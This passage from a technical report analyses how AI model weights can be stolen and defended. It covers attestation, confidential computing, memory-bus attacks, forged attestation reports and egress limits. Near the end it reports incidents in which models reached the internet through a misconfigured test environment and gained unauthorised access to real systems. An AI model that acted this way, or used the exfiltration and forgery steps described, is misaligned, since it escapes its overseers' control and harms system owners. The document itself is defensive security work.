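*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents the first attestation system to cover a CPU program and its GPU code together. Earlier GPU attestation checked code only when the GPU loaded it, although other researchers had shown that an oversized input can hijack a program running on a GPU. *WarpGuard* logs jumps for groups of 32 GPU threads and checks that each point in the CPU program launches only the GPU code it should. It detected a reproduction of that attack. But the prototype ran on a small embedded board, the Jetson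 Orin Nano, and its threat model assumes that the operating system and GPU driver are trustworthy.

*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a protected monitor that runs inside the application's own memory space to reduce the overhead of frequent measurements. For control-flow measurement, this was 30 to 55 times faster than using a separate process. The design is for mobile and edge devices. Like the previous system, it assumes a sound kernel, so neither would help once an attacker controls a node's kernel.

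Even perfect control-flow attestation could miss information leaks, which matter especially for weights. Ammar and colleagues exclude leaks from their classification of attacks because a leak doesn't violate integrity. If a crafted request made the serving program read past the end of a buffer and return part of the weights, the program might still take the same path as for a normal request. Data-flow attestation could help if it recorded the request and the verifier recognised the request as malicious.

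### How much can leave before the next check

Even a check that detects the theft may do so too late. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters at one byte each, or 1 terabyte, and a thief starts sending it out immediately after the node passes a check. The table assumes that the thief can use the full speed of the connection.

| Connection | Sent in 60 seconds | Share of the model | Time to send the whole model |
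| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Gbit/s | 7.5 GB | 0.75% | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 75 GB | 7.5% | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
| 100 Gbit/s | 750 GB | 75% | 80 seconds |

A check after 60 seconds could still stop a thief from copying most of the model at 10 Gbit/s, but at 100 Gbit/s three quarters of it would already be copied. The thief would need the rest for a working model, and could get it from another node that holds the same weights, given access. A thief who blocks the node's reports might have the full two minutes before the operator's system reacts, which is enough to send the entire model at 100 Gbit/s.

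A thief who starts at a random moment waits 30 seconds on average for the next check, which halves the amounts in the table. The operator's response time then adds to them:

data lost = connection speed × (time until the check + time to respond)

To limit the loss to 1% of the model at 100 Gbit/s, the operator would have to detect the theft and block the connection within 0.8 seconds. A check every 60 seconds is too slow for this. An eBPF filter could block unapproved connections before any data leaves, but it wouldn't stop a thief who used an approved one. Capping outbound bandwidth would slow the theft, which would make the 60-second check much more useful.

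### What continuous evidence adds to P4

Unlike a repeated boot quote, runtime evidence supports P4. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, 99,050 nodes had a clean boot quote. Attackers had tampered with 50 of them at boot and compromised another 1,000 afterwards. Suppose runtime checks detect 80% of the 1,000 and none of the 50, with no false alarms. The operator removes the 800 detected nodes, which leaves 98,250 nodes, 250 of them compromised. The compromised share of nodes that pass falls from 1.06% to about 0.25%.

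The 80% figure is invented. The true figure would be higher for attackers who install standard rootkits and lower for those who know which checks the operator runs. The improvement also applies only to the nodes' current state. If half of the 800 detected intruders had already sent out the weights, the operator would have suffered 400 thefts on nodes it correctly identified as compromised.

Attestation can't directly prove that the weights are still secret, because copying them doesn't change the node. Suppose an intruder gets in just after a check at 02:00, copies part of the weights, removes every trace of the attack and leaves before the check at 02:01. The node correctly passes the second check because it is again running only approved software. P4 holds again, but the intruder still has the copy.

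Secrecy depends on every read of the weights since the node loaded them, including reads by authorised software (P5, authorised use) and by equipment outside the measured system (P6, isolation). A long series of passed checks is still indirect evidence of secrecy, since many thefts would have caused a check to fail. It is weak evidence against theft by someone who works between checks or uses only permitted programs and connections.

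## What changes when weights are held in confidential-computing hardware

Even if a node runs exactly the software it measured, someone can still steal the weights by reading its memory from outside. A clean boot quote does not rule this out. P6 (isolation) is the premise that nobody can read the memory this way, but on an ordinary node several parties can. If the serving program runs in a virtual machine, the hypervisor and anyone who controls the host's kernel can read all of that virtual machine's memory. Network cards and other devices can read memory without going through the processor, unless the host restricts them. A technician can also attach a probe to the memory modules, which hold the weights in plaintext.

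Confidential-computing hardware encrypts memory with keys that the host's software can't read, and signs evidence that the protection is on. It protects well against hostile software on the host, but poorly against somebody who can open the server.

### How a confidential VM shuts out the host

AMD's SEV-SNP, a typical design, is built on the assumption that the hypervisor is an attacker. According to Asad and colleagues, such an attacker can read and write any of the host's memory, pause or copy a virtual machine, and choose which physical page holds each piece of the virtual machine's data.

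A small security processor on the CPU chip creates a random AES key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the CPU and main memory. No software on the main cores can read the key. Data is plaintext inside the CPU, and the controller encrypts it on the way to memory, so a hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory gets ciphertext. The CPU also encrypts the virtual machine's registers whenever the hypervisor takes over.

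Even when memory is encrypted, a hypervisor could restore an old copy of a page's ciphertext or swap one page for another, and the virtual machine would then work on the wrong data. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table that records, for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, which virtual machine owns the page and the address at which it should appear.

To point the virtual machine's address A to a different page, the hypervisor has to register the new page in the table, and the hardware then marks that page as not yet accepted. When the virtual machine next reads A, the processor raises an exception. The virtual machine has already accepted a page at A, so it can detect the swap and should shut down. The same table stops devices from reading the virtual machine's private pages.

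The security processor also measures the virtual machine's starting contents, page by page, in a chain of hashes much like a PCR. It computes these hashes itself, whereas a TPM depends on the host's firmware to send it accurate ones. The owner of the weights therefore doesn't need to know what the host booted. The verifier also has to check settings in the signed report, including whether debugging is on, because a correct measurement doesn't protect the weights if the host can debug the virtual machine.

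### Extending the protection to GPUs

A confidential VM protects main memory but not the GPUs' own memory, which also holds the weights. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey by elsiejang1 from around the start of 2026, lists NVIDIA's H100, which shipped with confidential computing in July 2023, as the first GPU to support it. The survey found no other accelerator with the feature on the chip. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium lacked it, and AMD's GPUs could join a confidential VM over an encrypted link but had no protected area of their own.

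*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes how the protection works on Blackwell, the generation after the H100. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, produces a signed report, and releases the session keys only after the chain of evidence is verified. The driver inside the confidential VM then encrypts data before placing it in a buffer the GPU can reach, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. Commands sent to the GPU and traffic between GPUs over NVLink are also encrypted. The GPU also restricts its precise timers and turns off its profiling tools, since both could leak information about protected memory.

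Sources differ on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. The Blackwell benchmark's introduction describes the weights as encrypted there, but its detailed account of the encryption covers only the links and the command channel. elsiejang1 writes that the H100 protects its memory with access control, not encryption. If so, the weights are plaintext in GPU memory, and their secrecy depends on the GPU blocking requests from the host. The lack of encryption matters little against an attacker on the host if the access control has no flaws.

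The slowdown from confidential computing is now small enough that it is rarely a good reason to leave the feature off. The benchmark compared runs with and without it on the same server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, and training lost 10% to 13%. Some standard serving software lost 30% to 40%, mostly because of settings that an operator can change. Copying data to a GPU is limited to about 10 gigabytes per second, so filling a B200's 183 gigabytes takes around 18 seconds, but a serving program does this only when it loads the model. The benchmark measured speed and did not test whether the protection is secure.

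### Decrypting in the accelerator or in the CPU first

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two designs for accelerators with built-in protection, which differ in where the weights become plaintext. In the first, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights. It either generates the key or gets it from a service that has checked the accelerator's attestation report. The CPU doesn't need a TEE because it only passes along ciphertext that it can't read. In the second, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again before sending them to the accelerator. NVIDIA's Blackwell setup is an example of the second design, because software inside the confidential VM handles the encryption for the GPU.

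| | Only the accelerator decrypts | A CPU TEE decrypts first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the weights are plaintext | Accelerator | CPU TEE and accelerator |
| Evidence the key service needs | The accelerator's report | Reports from both, and proof that they belong to the same machine |
| What an attacker finds after taking over the software on the CPU | Encrypted weights | The weights, or the key to them |
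| What a probe on main memory could pick up | Encrypted weights | Traffic from a TEE that handles the weights and their key |

Decrypting only in the accelerator is safer for the weights because the operating system, the serving framework and the CPU libraries, which contain most of the exploitable code, never handle the decrypted weights. But the accelerator must then do more itself, including obtaining keys, and its firmware must have no command that returns the weights. The design for edge chips in *Tessera* comes close to this. Large data-centre systems mostly decrypt on the CPU, partly because serving software already runs there.

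Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a fallback for accelerators without built-in protection, in which the hardware or hypervisor lets only the CPU's TEE use the accelerator. They warn that this is not fully secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

### The claim that this evidence supports

If a confidential VM and its GPUs produce valid reports, software on the host, including its kernel and hypervisor, should not be able to read the weights while the approved VM is using them, even if an attacker took over the host before it booted. This is a stronger claim than a boot quote supports. The next table applies it to each place where the weights may be, assuming that an attacker fully controls the host and that a CPU TEE decrypts the weights on a Blackwell system.

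| Place | What the attacker on the host can read |
| --- | --- |
| File in storage | Ciphertext, if the decryption happens inside the virtual machine |
| Page cache and process memory of the virtual machine | Ciphertext |
| Transfer buffers | Ciphertext |
| GPU memory | Nothing, if the GPU's access control works |
| Links between GPUs in one server | Ciphertext |
| Links between servers | Plaintext, unless software inside the virtual machine encrypts the traffic |
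| Checkpoints | Plaintext, unless software inside the virtual machine encrypts them |
| Crash dumps | Ciphertext in dumps that the host makes, but perhaps plaintext in those that the virtual machine writes to disk |

The largest models depend on the links between servers. A server with eight B200s has about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least two servers. The Blackwell benchmark notes that confidential computing makes transfers between servers harder, but it does not measure the overhead.

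The 2026 flaw Copy Fail let any local user become root. An attacker who used it on the host's kernel would control the host but find only ciphertext in the virtual machine's memory. If the attacker used it on the kernel inside the virtual machine, the weights would be as exposed as on an ordinary node.

### Flaws inside the boundary

A confidential VM encrypts memory for any software running inside it, including an intruder's. If a crafted request gives an attacker control of the serving program, the CPU and GPU will decrypt the weights for them. The slower encrypted link barely helps, since copying 183 gigabytes back from a B200 would still take only about 17 seconds. P3 (soundness) and P5 (authorised use) are therefore as necessary as before.

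Confidential computing also requires the software inside a virtual machine to defend against the host. An operating system normally trusts its host to provide disks, a network and a clock. Inside a confidential virtual machine it has to treat all of them as hostile, and most of the code wasn't written for that. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker on the host could pose as a server and exploit bugs in the virtual machine's clients for encrypted connections, domain-name lookups or key requests. The flaw Trail of Bits reported, involving a disk header with a "null" cipher, was of this type.

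Old software is another risk. If an operator retires a virtual-machine image because of a known flaw but leaves its measurement in the key-release policy, an attacker who controls a host can start the old image, let it attest and receive the weight key, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The operator can prevent it at no cost by removing the old measurement as soon as the flaw is known, but somebody has to remember to do so.

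Running less software helps with all three problems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image, adding only the libraries the program needs, and auditing those. This is easy for a key service but hard for a modern inference framework with hundreds of dependencies.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Between 2024 and 2025, researchers published three cheap physical attacks on the memory of confidential VMs and similar TEEs.

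| Attack | Access | Cost | Hardware | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM | One-time access to a memory module | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Broke attestation |
| Battering RAM | Placing a circuit board between the memory and the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Extracted secrets, despite the fixes for BadRAM |
| TEE.fail | The same, plus control of the host's kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys and forged reports |

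Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor at startup. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) overwrote the data on this chip so that two addresses led to the same physical memory. In a toy example, a module with eight cells reports sixteen, so addresses 3 and 11 both reach cell 3. SEV-SNP's ownership table lists address 3 as the virtual machine's and address 11 as free, so the host is allowed to write to address 11, which overwrites the virtual machine's data.

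The host still can't decrypt the memory, but it can save a piece of ciphertext and put it back later, and SEV-SNP's memory encryption can't detect that the value is old. The researchers used this to break attestation, which was possible because the security processor keeps the virtual machine's launch measurement in encrypted main memory.

AMD responded by adding a startup check for such duplicate addresses, and the attestation report now shows whether the check ran. Intel's processors have a similar check.

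**Battering RAM.** A startup check can't detect a duplicate address that appears afterwards. The same group built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the memory module and its slot and can redirect addresses while the server runs. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the work, says this defeats the firmware defences that followed BadRAM. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says the necessary access could be available to maintenance staff or through government surveillance, for example, and that the attack leaves no trace. Among Intel servers, the attack was specific to third-generation Xeons.

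Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to intercept. Earlier work had put the cost of interception equipment at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. It only reads memory traffic, and it can read only one channel. Intel's TEEs require at least sixteen channels, so the researchers modified the host's kernel to place the data they wanted on the channel they could read.

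An attacker can recover secrets just by observing encrypted memory traffic because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers applied this to the program that certifies attestation keys on Intel servers. The program uses a fresh secret number k for each signature. To compute with k quickly, it fills a table with prepared values, then looks up entries according to the digits of k. The researchers recovered k by matching the ciphertexts of the lookups to those of the table.

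Anyone who knows k for a single signature can calculate the private key. In ECDSA, the signature scheme involved, a signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

where h is the hash of the message, d the private key and n a public constant. Rearranging gives

d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

In a toy version with n = 23, suppose the attacker sees h = 4, r = 3 and s = 5, and has learned that k = 5. Then d = (25 − 4) / 3 = 7. Real keys have about 77 digits, but the calculation is the same.

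With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for any software on any machine, and Intel's status for the attacked server was fully up to date. They could also present an NVIDIA GPU report from a different computer as their own, a cuckoo attack on the GPU. They ran a language-model application without a TEE, and it passed both checks. They also extracted signing keys from inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor but still send it over the memory bus.

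This does not mean that a thief could easily read two terabytes of weights off the bus. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary of predictable values, and weights are far less predictable than the entries of a known table. GPU memory is also harder to tap, because data-centre GPUs put it in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues name in-package memory and stronger encryption as the two fundamental remedies, though Intel, AMD and Arm have all given up the stronger encryption in their server designs. However, a thief does not need to read the weights from memory if a short key will decrypt the weight file.

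### How a forged report leads to the weights

Whoever can forge attestation reports can ask the key broker for the weight key directly:

1. The attacker extracts a signing key from one processor, perhaps a second-hand one at home.
2. On an ordinary computer, the attacker generates a key pair and writes a report containing the approved measurement, the broker's nonce and the new public key.
3. The attacker signs the report with the extracted key.
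4. The broker finds a valid signature and an approved measurement, and encrypts the weight key to the attacker's public key.
5. The attacker decrypts a stolen copy of the encrypted weight file.

A broker that accepts any genuine processor is only as safe as the weakest processor of that type anywhere in the world. An attacker who compromises that processor doesn't need to attack the server that holds the weights, and can succeed even if that server's memory encryption works perfectly.

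*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only way to forge attestations on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives each chip's signing keys by hashing a secret seed repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. Someone who learns the key material for version 5 can hash it again to get version 4's, but can't reverse the hash to get version 6's. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore be unable to impersonate new firmware, unless they get the seed.

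To get it, the researchers first loaded old firmware with a known decryption flaw, which let them run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses around the seed against reading but not properly against writing. One of their methods burns the attacker's own public key into the chip, so that it accepts malicious firmware with a high version number. The other recovers the seed bit by bit through a side channel. The code for the whole attack is public.

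This result undermines SEV-SNP's promise more than the physical attacks do. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite its firmware, which the researchers did through the server's management controller. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand that kind of attacker.

To defend themselves, brokers can refuse Milan processors, since the report and its certificates identify the processor family. They can also keep a list of chips that the operator has enrolled, as Chuang and colleagues suggest, and reject keys from any other machine, such as somebody's home server. Some cloud providers sign with a type of key whose certificate leaves out the chip's identity, which makes the list harder to enforce. The list also doesn't help if the attacker can extract the key from an enrolled machine.

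### Side channels

A hypervisor that can't read a virtual machine's memory can still observe which pages the machine uses and how long each operation takes, according to Asad and colleagues. According to elsiejang1, some of the data that coordinates the CPU with an H100 GPU is in plaintext, and the timing of transfers could reveal information.

Memory access patterns probably pose a modest risk to weights. A serving program reads most of its weights in the same order for every request, so the pattern reveals more about the model's architecture than about the weights' values. Deterministic encryption is the exception because it leaks information about those values. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. AMD's newer processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, and the owner of the weights should require this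 setting and check for it in the attestation report.

Sharing a GPU can also expose a customer's work to other customers. *PAGE404* (October 2026) describes side channels on NVIDIA's GH200, which links a CPU and a GPU so that each can use the other's memory. One customer could spy on another's work even though each had a separate partition of the GPU, and could learn something about a neighbour's CPU work even when that neighbour wasn't using the GPU. Inferring what a neighbour is running reveals far less than copying its weights would, and the finding doesn't establish that the leak persists when confidential computing is on. But an operator with valuable weights can avoid the problem by not sharing the machine.

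### Whether the owner can distrust the site operator

The chip makers say their protections don't cover these physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), published the day Battering RAM was disclosed, states that the exploit is outside SEV-SNP's threat model and that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on TEE.fail, and Intel also continued to treat such attacks as out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically.

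A fix for existing processors is unlikely. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption. Intel's older TEE for personal computers did use encryption that varied with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte on servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel dropped it partly because it was slow, and concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic.

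The vendors' position is consistent, and they state it openly in their technical documents. But it undercuts the usual sales pitch that customers no longer have to trust the cloud provider. Asad and colleagues point out that in most clouds, one company both runs the hypervisor and owns the building. SEV-SNP's design treats that company as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor but as completely trusted when it controls the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise concludes that customers must rely on cloud providers to guard the hardware.

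How much physical attacks matter depends on whom the owner distrusts. Confidential computing deals with most of the risk from a remote intruder, a careless administrator or another customer, because none of them can open the server. To stop a single dishonest technician, the owner relies mainly on the operator's guards, cameras and rules about working in pairs, and should ask about them. *TEE Anchor* reasonably predicts that well-guarded data centres will resist physical attacks better.

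Attestation isn't enough if the owner of the weights distrusts the server's operator. A malicious operator can prove that the server is in a particular data centre and uses approved chips, because it runs that data centre and has those chips. Fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off, so the owner might notice an unexplained restart, but the operator could fit it before the weights arrive. The equipment costs under $1,000, which is no obstacle to a company or government that wants a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The skill required is a bigger obstacle, though published instructions reduce it.

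If an AI developer places its weights on a customer's premises, confidential computing would stop the customer's administrators from copying them with ordinary tools. Instead of copying the weights quietly, a thief would have to attack the hardware deliberately, which a contract can forbid. If theft of the weights would cause serious harm, the developer would also need its own people to control access to the machines, or it should keep the weights at a site it trusts.

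## Controls that limit weight theft from a node already compromised

Weights can leave a node that still passes attestation, because approved software can copy them out while doing only what its design allows. This can happen even if the node's measurements are all genuine, it has no exploitable flaw, it runs only the software it measured, and nothing outside it can read its memory. An engineer investigating a crash might attach the approved debugger to the serving program, save its memory to a file and upload the file to a supplier's support site. A training job might write its hourly checkpoint to a storage address that someone has changed to an outside account. An administrator might copy the weight file with the backup tool and sell it.

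These cases violate P5 (authorised use), the premise that nobody can use permitted software or access to copy the weights out. A quote might show that the debugger on the node is approved, but not what the engineer did with it. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, calls this the "trusted-but-over-authorized" case, in which the requester's identity is genuine and the hardware passes attestation, but the requester has no right to export the result. The draft proposes a gate at the boundary that checks the destination and size of every release of sensitive model data, as well as how much has already left.

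Operators can restrict what people and programs do on the node, but an attacker who controls the kernel can remove most of these restrictions. A limit on the data leaving the network still works against such an attacker.

### How an egress limit uses the size of the weights

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It works because weights are far larger than the text a model normally produces. A token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step, takes up about four bytes as text. A node that produces 10,000 tokens a second therefore sends out only 40 kilobytes a second, or 0.32 Mbit/s. Its model may be a terabyte. The time to send the model is

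time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / limit in bits per second

| Outbound limit | 1 TB of weights | The same weights compressed to 500 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days |

A limit of 1 Mbit/s leaves this node enough bandwidth to answer its users and makes detection much more useful. In 60 seconds, the default interval between checks in MITRE's framework, a thief sending data at the full 1 Mbit/s gets less than 0.001% of the model. Weekly reboots are too infrequent to stop theft over a fast connection, but with this limit they would cut the thief off with at most 7.6% of the model.

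The thief also has to choose between speed and stealth. Using all the spare capacity would triple the node's usual traffic, and the theft would still take 136 days. Adding only 10% to the usual traffic would be much harder to notice, but the theft would take almost eight years.

The cap alone doesn't make theft impossible, because a model may stay in service for longer than 93 days. To keep a thief from sending out a terabyte in two years, the limit would have to be about 0.13 Mbit/s, which is less than the node needs for its ordinary responses. The operator still has to detect the theft, but has weeks to do it instead of minutes.

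The cap on outbound data has to be enforced outside the node, because an attacker with root can delete a firewall rule on the node. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states, proposes hardware that limits how fast data can leave a "Weight Enclave". The enclave is an isolated network that contains only the systems that need direct access to the weights. The limit is meant to hold even if nobody notices the attempted theft.

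Every route by which data can leave the server needs the same limit. Das lists diagnostic tools, telemetry (the routine reports that machines send about themselves), storage and direct links between devices as possible ways around a gate. A server's management controller often has its own network port, which a cap on the main connection would not cover.

### Ways around the limit

A thief who compresses the weights without losing information saves little time, because trained weights look much like random numbers. Rounding the weights saves more. Storing each one-byte weight in four bits halves the file, usually with a modest loss of quality. Using two bits would cut the time to send the weights out at 1 Mbit/s to 23 days, but would damage the model more. An operator can offset savings of this size by lowering the bandwidth cap.

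Small secrets are a bigger problem because an attacker can send them out quickly despite the cap. Half of a large model is rarely useful, but a company that has adapted a public model may keep all its own work in a two-gigabyte add-on file, which an attacker could send out in under four and a half hours at 1 Mbit/s. A decryption key is far smaller still, so the cap protects encrypted weights only if every copy of the encrypted file is also behind it.

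A thief who controls 100 nodes can send a different part of the model from each. If each node is limited to 1 Mbit/s, together they can send a one-terabyte model in 22 hours. A shared cap on the whole network would have to allow the service's legitimate output, which is 320 Mbit/s of text for a service with 1,000 of these nodes. At that rate, a terabyte takes 6.9 hours. A service's output grows with its number of users while the model stays the same size, so a shared cap protects a large service less well than a small one.

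Using both caps helps because a thief on one node still needs 93 days, and a thief who used the entire shared capacity would displace every customer's responses, which somebody would notice. A model may also be served from separate sites. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed its model Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. A thief with access at several sites could take part of the model from each, so the sites' combined caps would have to be low enough.

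**Large legitimate outputs.** A 20-gigabyte video model might send each user a stream at 10 Mbit/s. At that rate, a thief could copy the whole model in 4.4 hours. Thiergart and colleagues state that their cap assumes a model much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they require other controls where that is false. They suggest reducing the outputs by moving systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from responses, or sending out only aggregated results.

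Training across several sites is harder to fit under a data transfer cap, because the sites may need to exchange about as much data as the weights contain. The draft standard requires any transfer above the cap to use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make distributed training infeasible, and speculate that sites could exchange disks daily instead.

**Removable media.** An administrator with a portable drive that writes 500 megabytes a second can copy a terabyte in 33 minutes, and a network cap doesn't slow the copying. The defences are physical, such as disabling ports, searching people and never leaving anyone alone with the machines. A thief can also hide a theft among official disk transfers. Encrypting each disk with a key that only the destination holds prevents the courier from reading it.

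**Copying the model's behaviour.** In distillation, an attacker trains another model on the first model's outputs, without access to the first model's weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post on that document, reports that Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a real improvement in another model's performance on high-risk tasks. If each transcript is 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them come to one gigabyte, a thousandth of the size of the model in the table, and would pass through a 1 Mbit/s limit in 2.2 hours. The traffic would not stand out, because the attacker would be collecting the transcripts through ordinary use of the model.

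An egress limit therefore doesn't protect a model's behaviour. Das also disclaims any ability to stop people from training on responses they are allowed to collect. Anthropic's defences against distillation instead act on the content of the outputs. In one, a smaller model paraphrases the text that the main model writes between tool calls. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the benefit of distillation for coding and cyber tasks in Anthropic's tests, with mixed results for biology, but the company describes them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass.

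Distillation is still a weaker attack than stealing the weights, which gives the thief the same model immediately. Anthropic, which wants governments to crack down on large-scale distillation, argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier but cannot give them equal or better models.

### Anthropic's account of its egress controls

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had introduced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls. Most of its more than 100 security controls were established practice elsewhere, but it described this one as more specific to protecting weights. Its systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. Anthropic's goal, which it expected to reach eventually, was to make the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised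 its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected.

Anthropic called the control experimental in the accompanying report. It said that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It described the limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection, should those become necessary. Its remaining tasks included reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways to bypass them.

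The February 2026 risk report claims only that the limits make theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Neither it nor the 2025 report gives the actual limit, so an outsider can't place Anthropic's controls in the table above. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report still listed egress limits among its ten weight-security controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which.

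Anthropic also doesn't claim that its full set of controls would stop the administrator in the thought experiment. The February report puts "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, and defines them as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An egress limit would still slow such a person down.

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But by 19 October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under air-gapped conditions, mostly to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on comparable physical security.

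Anthropic had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, and had begun signing all its internal token traffic. The stated purpose is to protect the integrity of the outputs, but such a check could also make it harder to hide stolen weights in responses, because a response carrying hidden data would differ from what the model should have produced. An attacker could still hide some data wherever the model can legitimately give several different answers.

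### Testing the limit and attesting the device that enforces it

A network diagram is poor evidence that a boundary works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which its models reached the internet from an outside company's test environment because someone had misconfigured it. The models then gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents did not involve model weights, but a similar misconfiguration could open a route around an egress limit.

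Better evidence comes from an exfiltration test, in which a team tries to get data out. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which Thiergart and colleagues build, requires such tests and lets each organisation decide how often to run them. A demanding version for model weights could work as follows:

1. The operator puts a terabyte of random data on a node in place of the weights.
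2. The testers get root on that node, so the test doesn't depend on the node being secure.
3. They spend 24 hours trying to send the data out by any route, including domain-name lookups, telemetry, backups and the management controller.
4. The operator counts the bytes that arrive outside and records when its staff or systems first noticed.

A working limit of 1 Mbit/s lets at most 10.8 gigabytes out in a day. If 50 gigabytes get out in a one-day test, some route bypasses the limit. If only 10 gigabytes get out but nobody notices, the limit works but detection doesn't. A second test with several nodes would show whether an attacker can get more data out by combining their limits.

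If a switch or gateway enforces the cap, boot attestation can show that this device started with approved firmware. A clean boot is also stronger evidence of correct behaviour for this device than for a GPU server, because the device can run very little software and needs no debugger, containers or inference framework. That inference still depends on P3 (soundness) and P4 (persistence), since an attacker could break into the device after it boots.

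The verifier also needs evidence of the limit itself. If an administrator can raise the cap from 1 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s in a settings file that the device doesn't measure, the quote will be the same at either setting. Das points out that if a cumulative limit keeps its count of released data in ordinary software, an attacker may be able to reset the allowance by restoring an old copy of the count. Das therefore requires a count that nobody can roll back, and warns operators not to present a gate built only in software as equal to one enforced by hardware. The simplest hardware limit is a link that physically can't carry more than 1 Mbit/s, whatever software is running.

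### Allow-listed code without an interactive shell

The engineer in the thought experiment could copy the weights because the node had a debugger and a way to run it. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose removing both. Systems in a Weight Enclave would run only programs on an approved list, and developers would have to test and sign all code before it enters. They would also ban interactive coding environments inside the enclave.

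The ban matters because a list of approved programs offers little protection if one of them can run arbitrary code. The Python interpreter has the same hash whether it is running the serving program or a three-line script that copies the weights. A shell raises the same problem because it lets an administrator combine approved tools to read, compress and send files. The list therefore has to cover scripts and settings as well as programs.

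This slows research, since nobody can test a new idea directly on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues place most experiments outside the enclave, in confined environments where untested code can run. Research on a model's internals still has to happen inside the enclave, using signed code. Their rule also goes further than the allow-listing Anthropic described in February 2026, which covered software on employees' devices. Allow-listing software on a laptop makes an employee's credentials harder to steal, but doesn't limit which programs can read the weights on a server.

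Allow-listing doesn't help with the checkpoint job, which has to be on the list. The operator can only narrow what the job does, for example by fixing its storage address in the signed code. An attacker who controls the kernel could switch off the list, so Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerators to also check signatures on everything they run, but note that code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on a TEE on the CPU.

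Testers can check whether the list works by trying to run an unsigned program, an altered script through an approved interpreter, and an outdated signed program with a known flaw. All three attempts should fail. Boot attestation can add evidence that the node started with enforcement on and the right signing keys, if the measured boot includes those settings.

### Two-person authorisation

Under two-person authorisation, nobody can access the weights without a second person's approval. In the system Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs access has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get that approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically.

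The rule can also be built into the key. Thiergart and colleagues mention "split-knowledge" schemes, in which each person holds only part of a secret. In the simplest version, the decryption key is the result of combining two shares with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

0110 XOR 1101 = 1011

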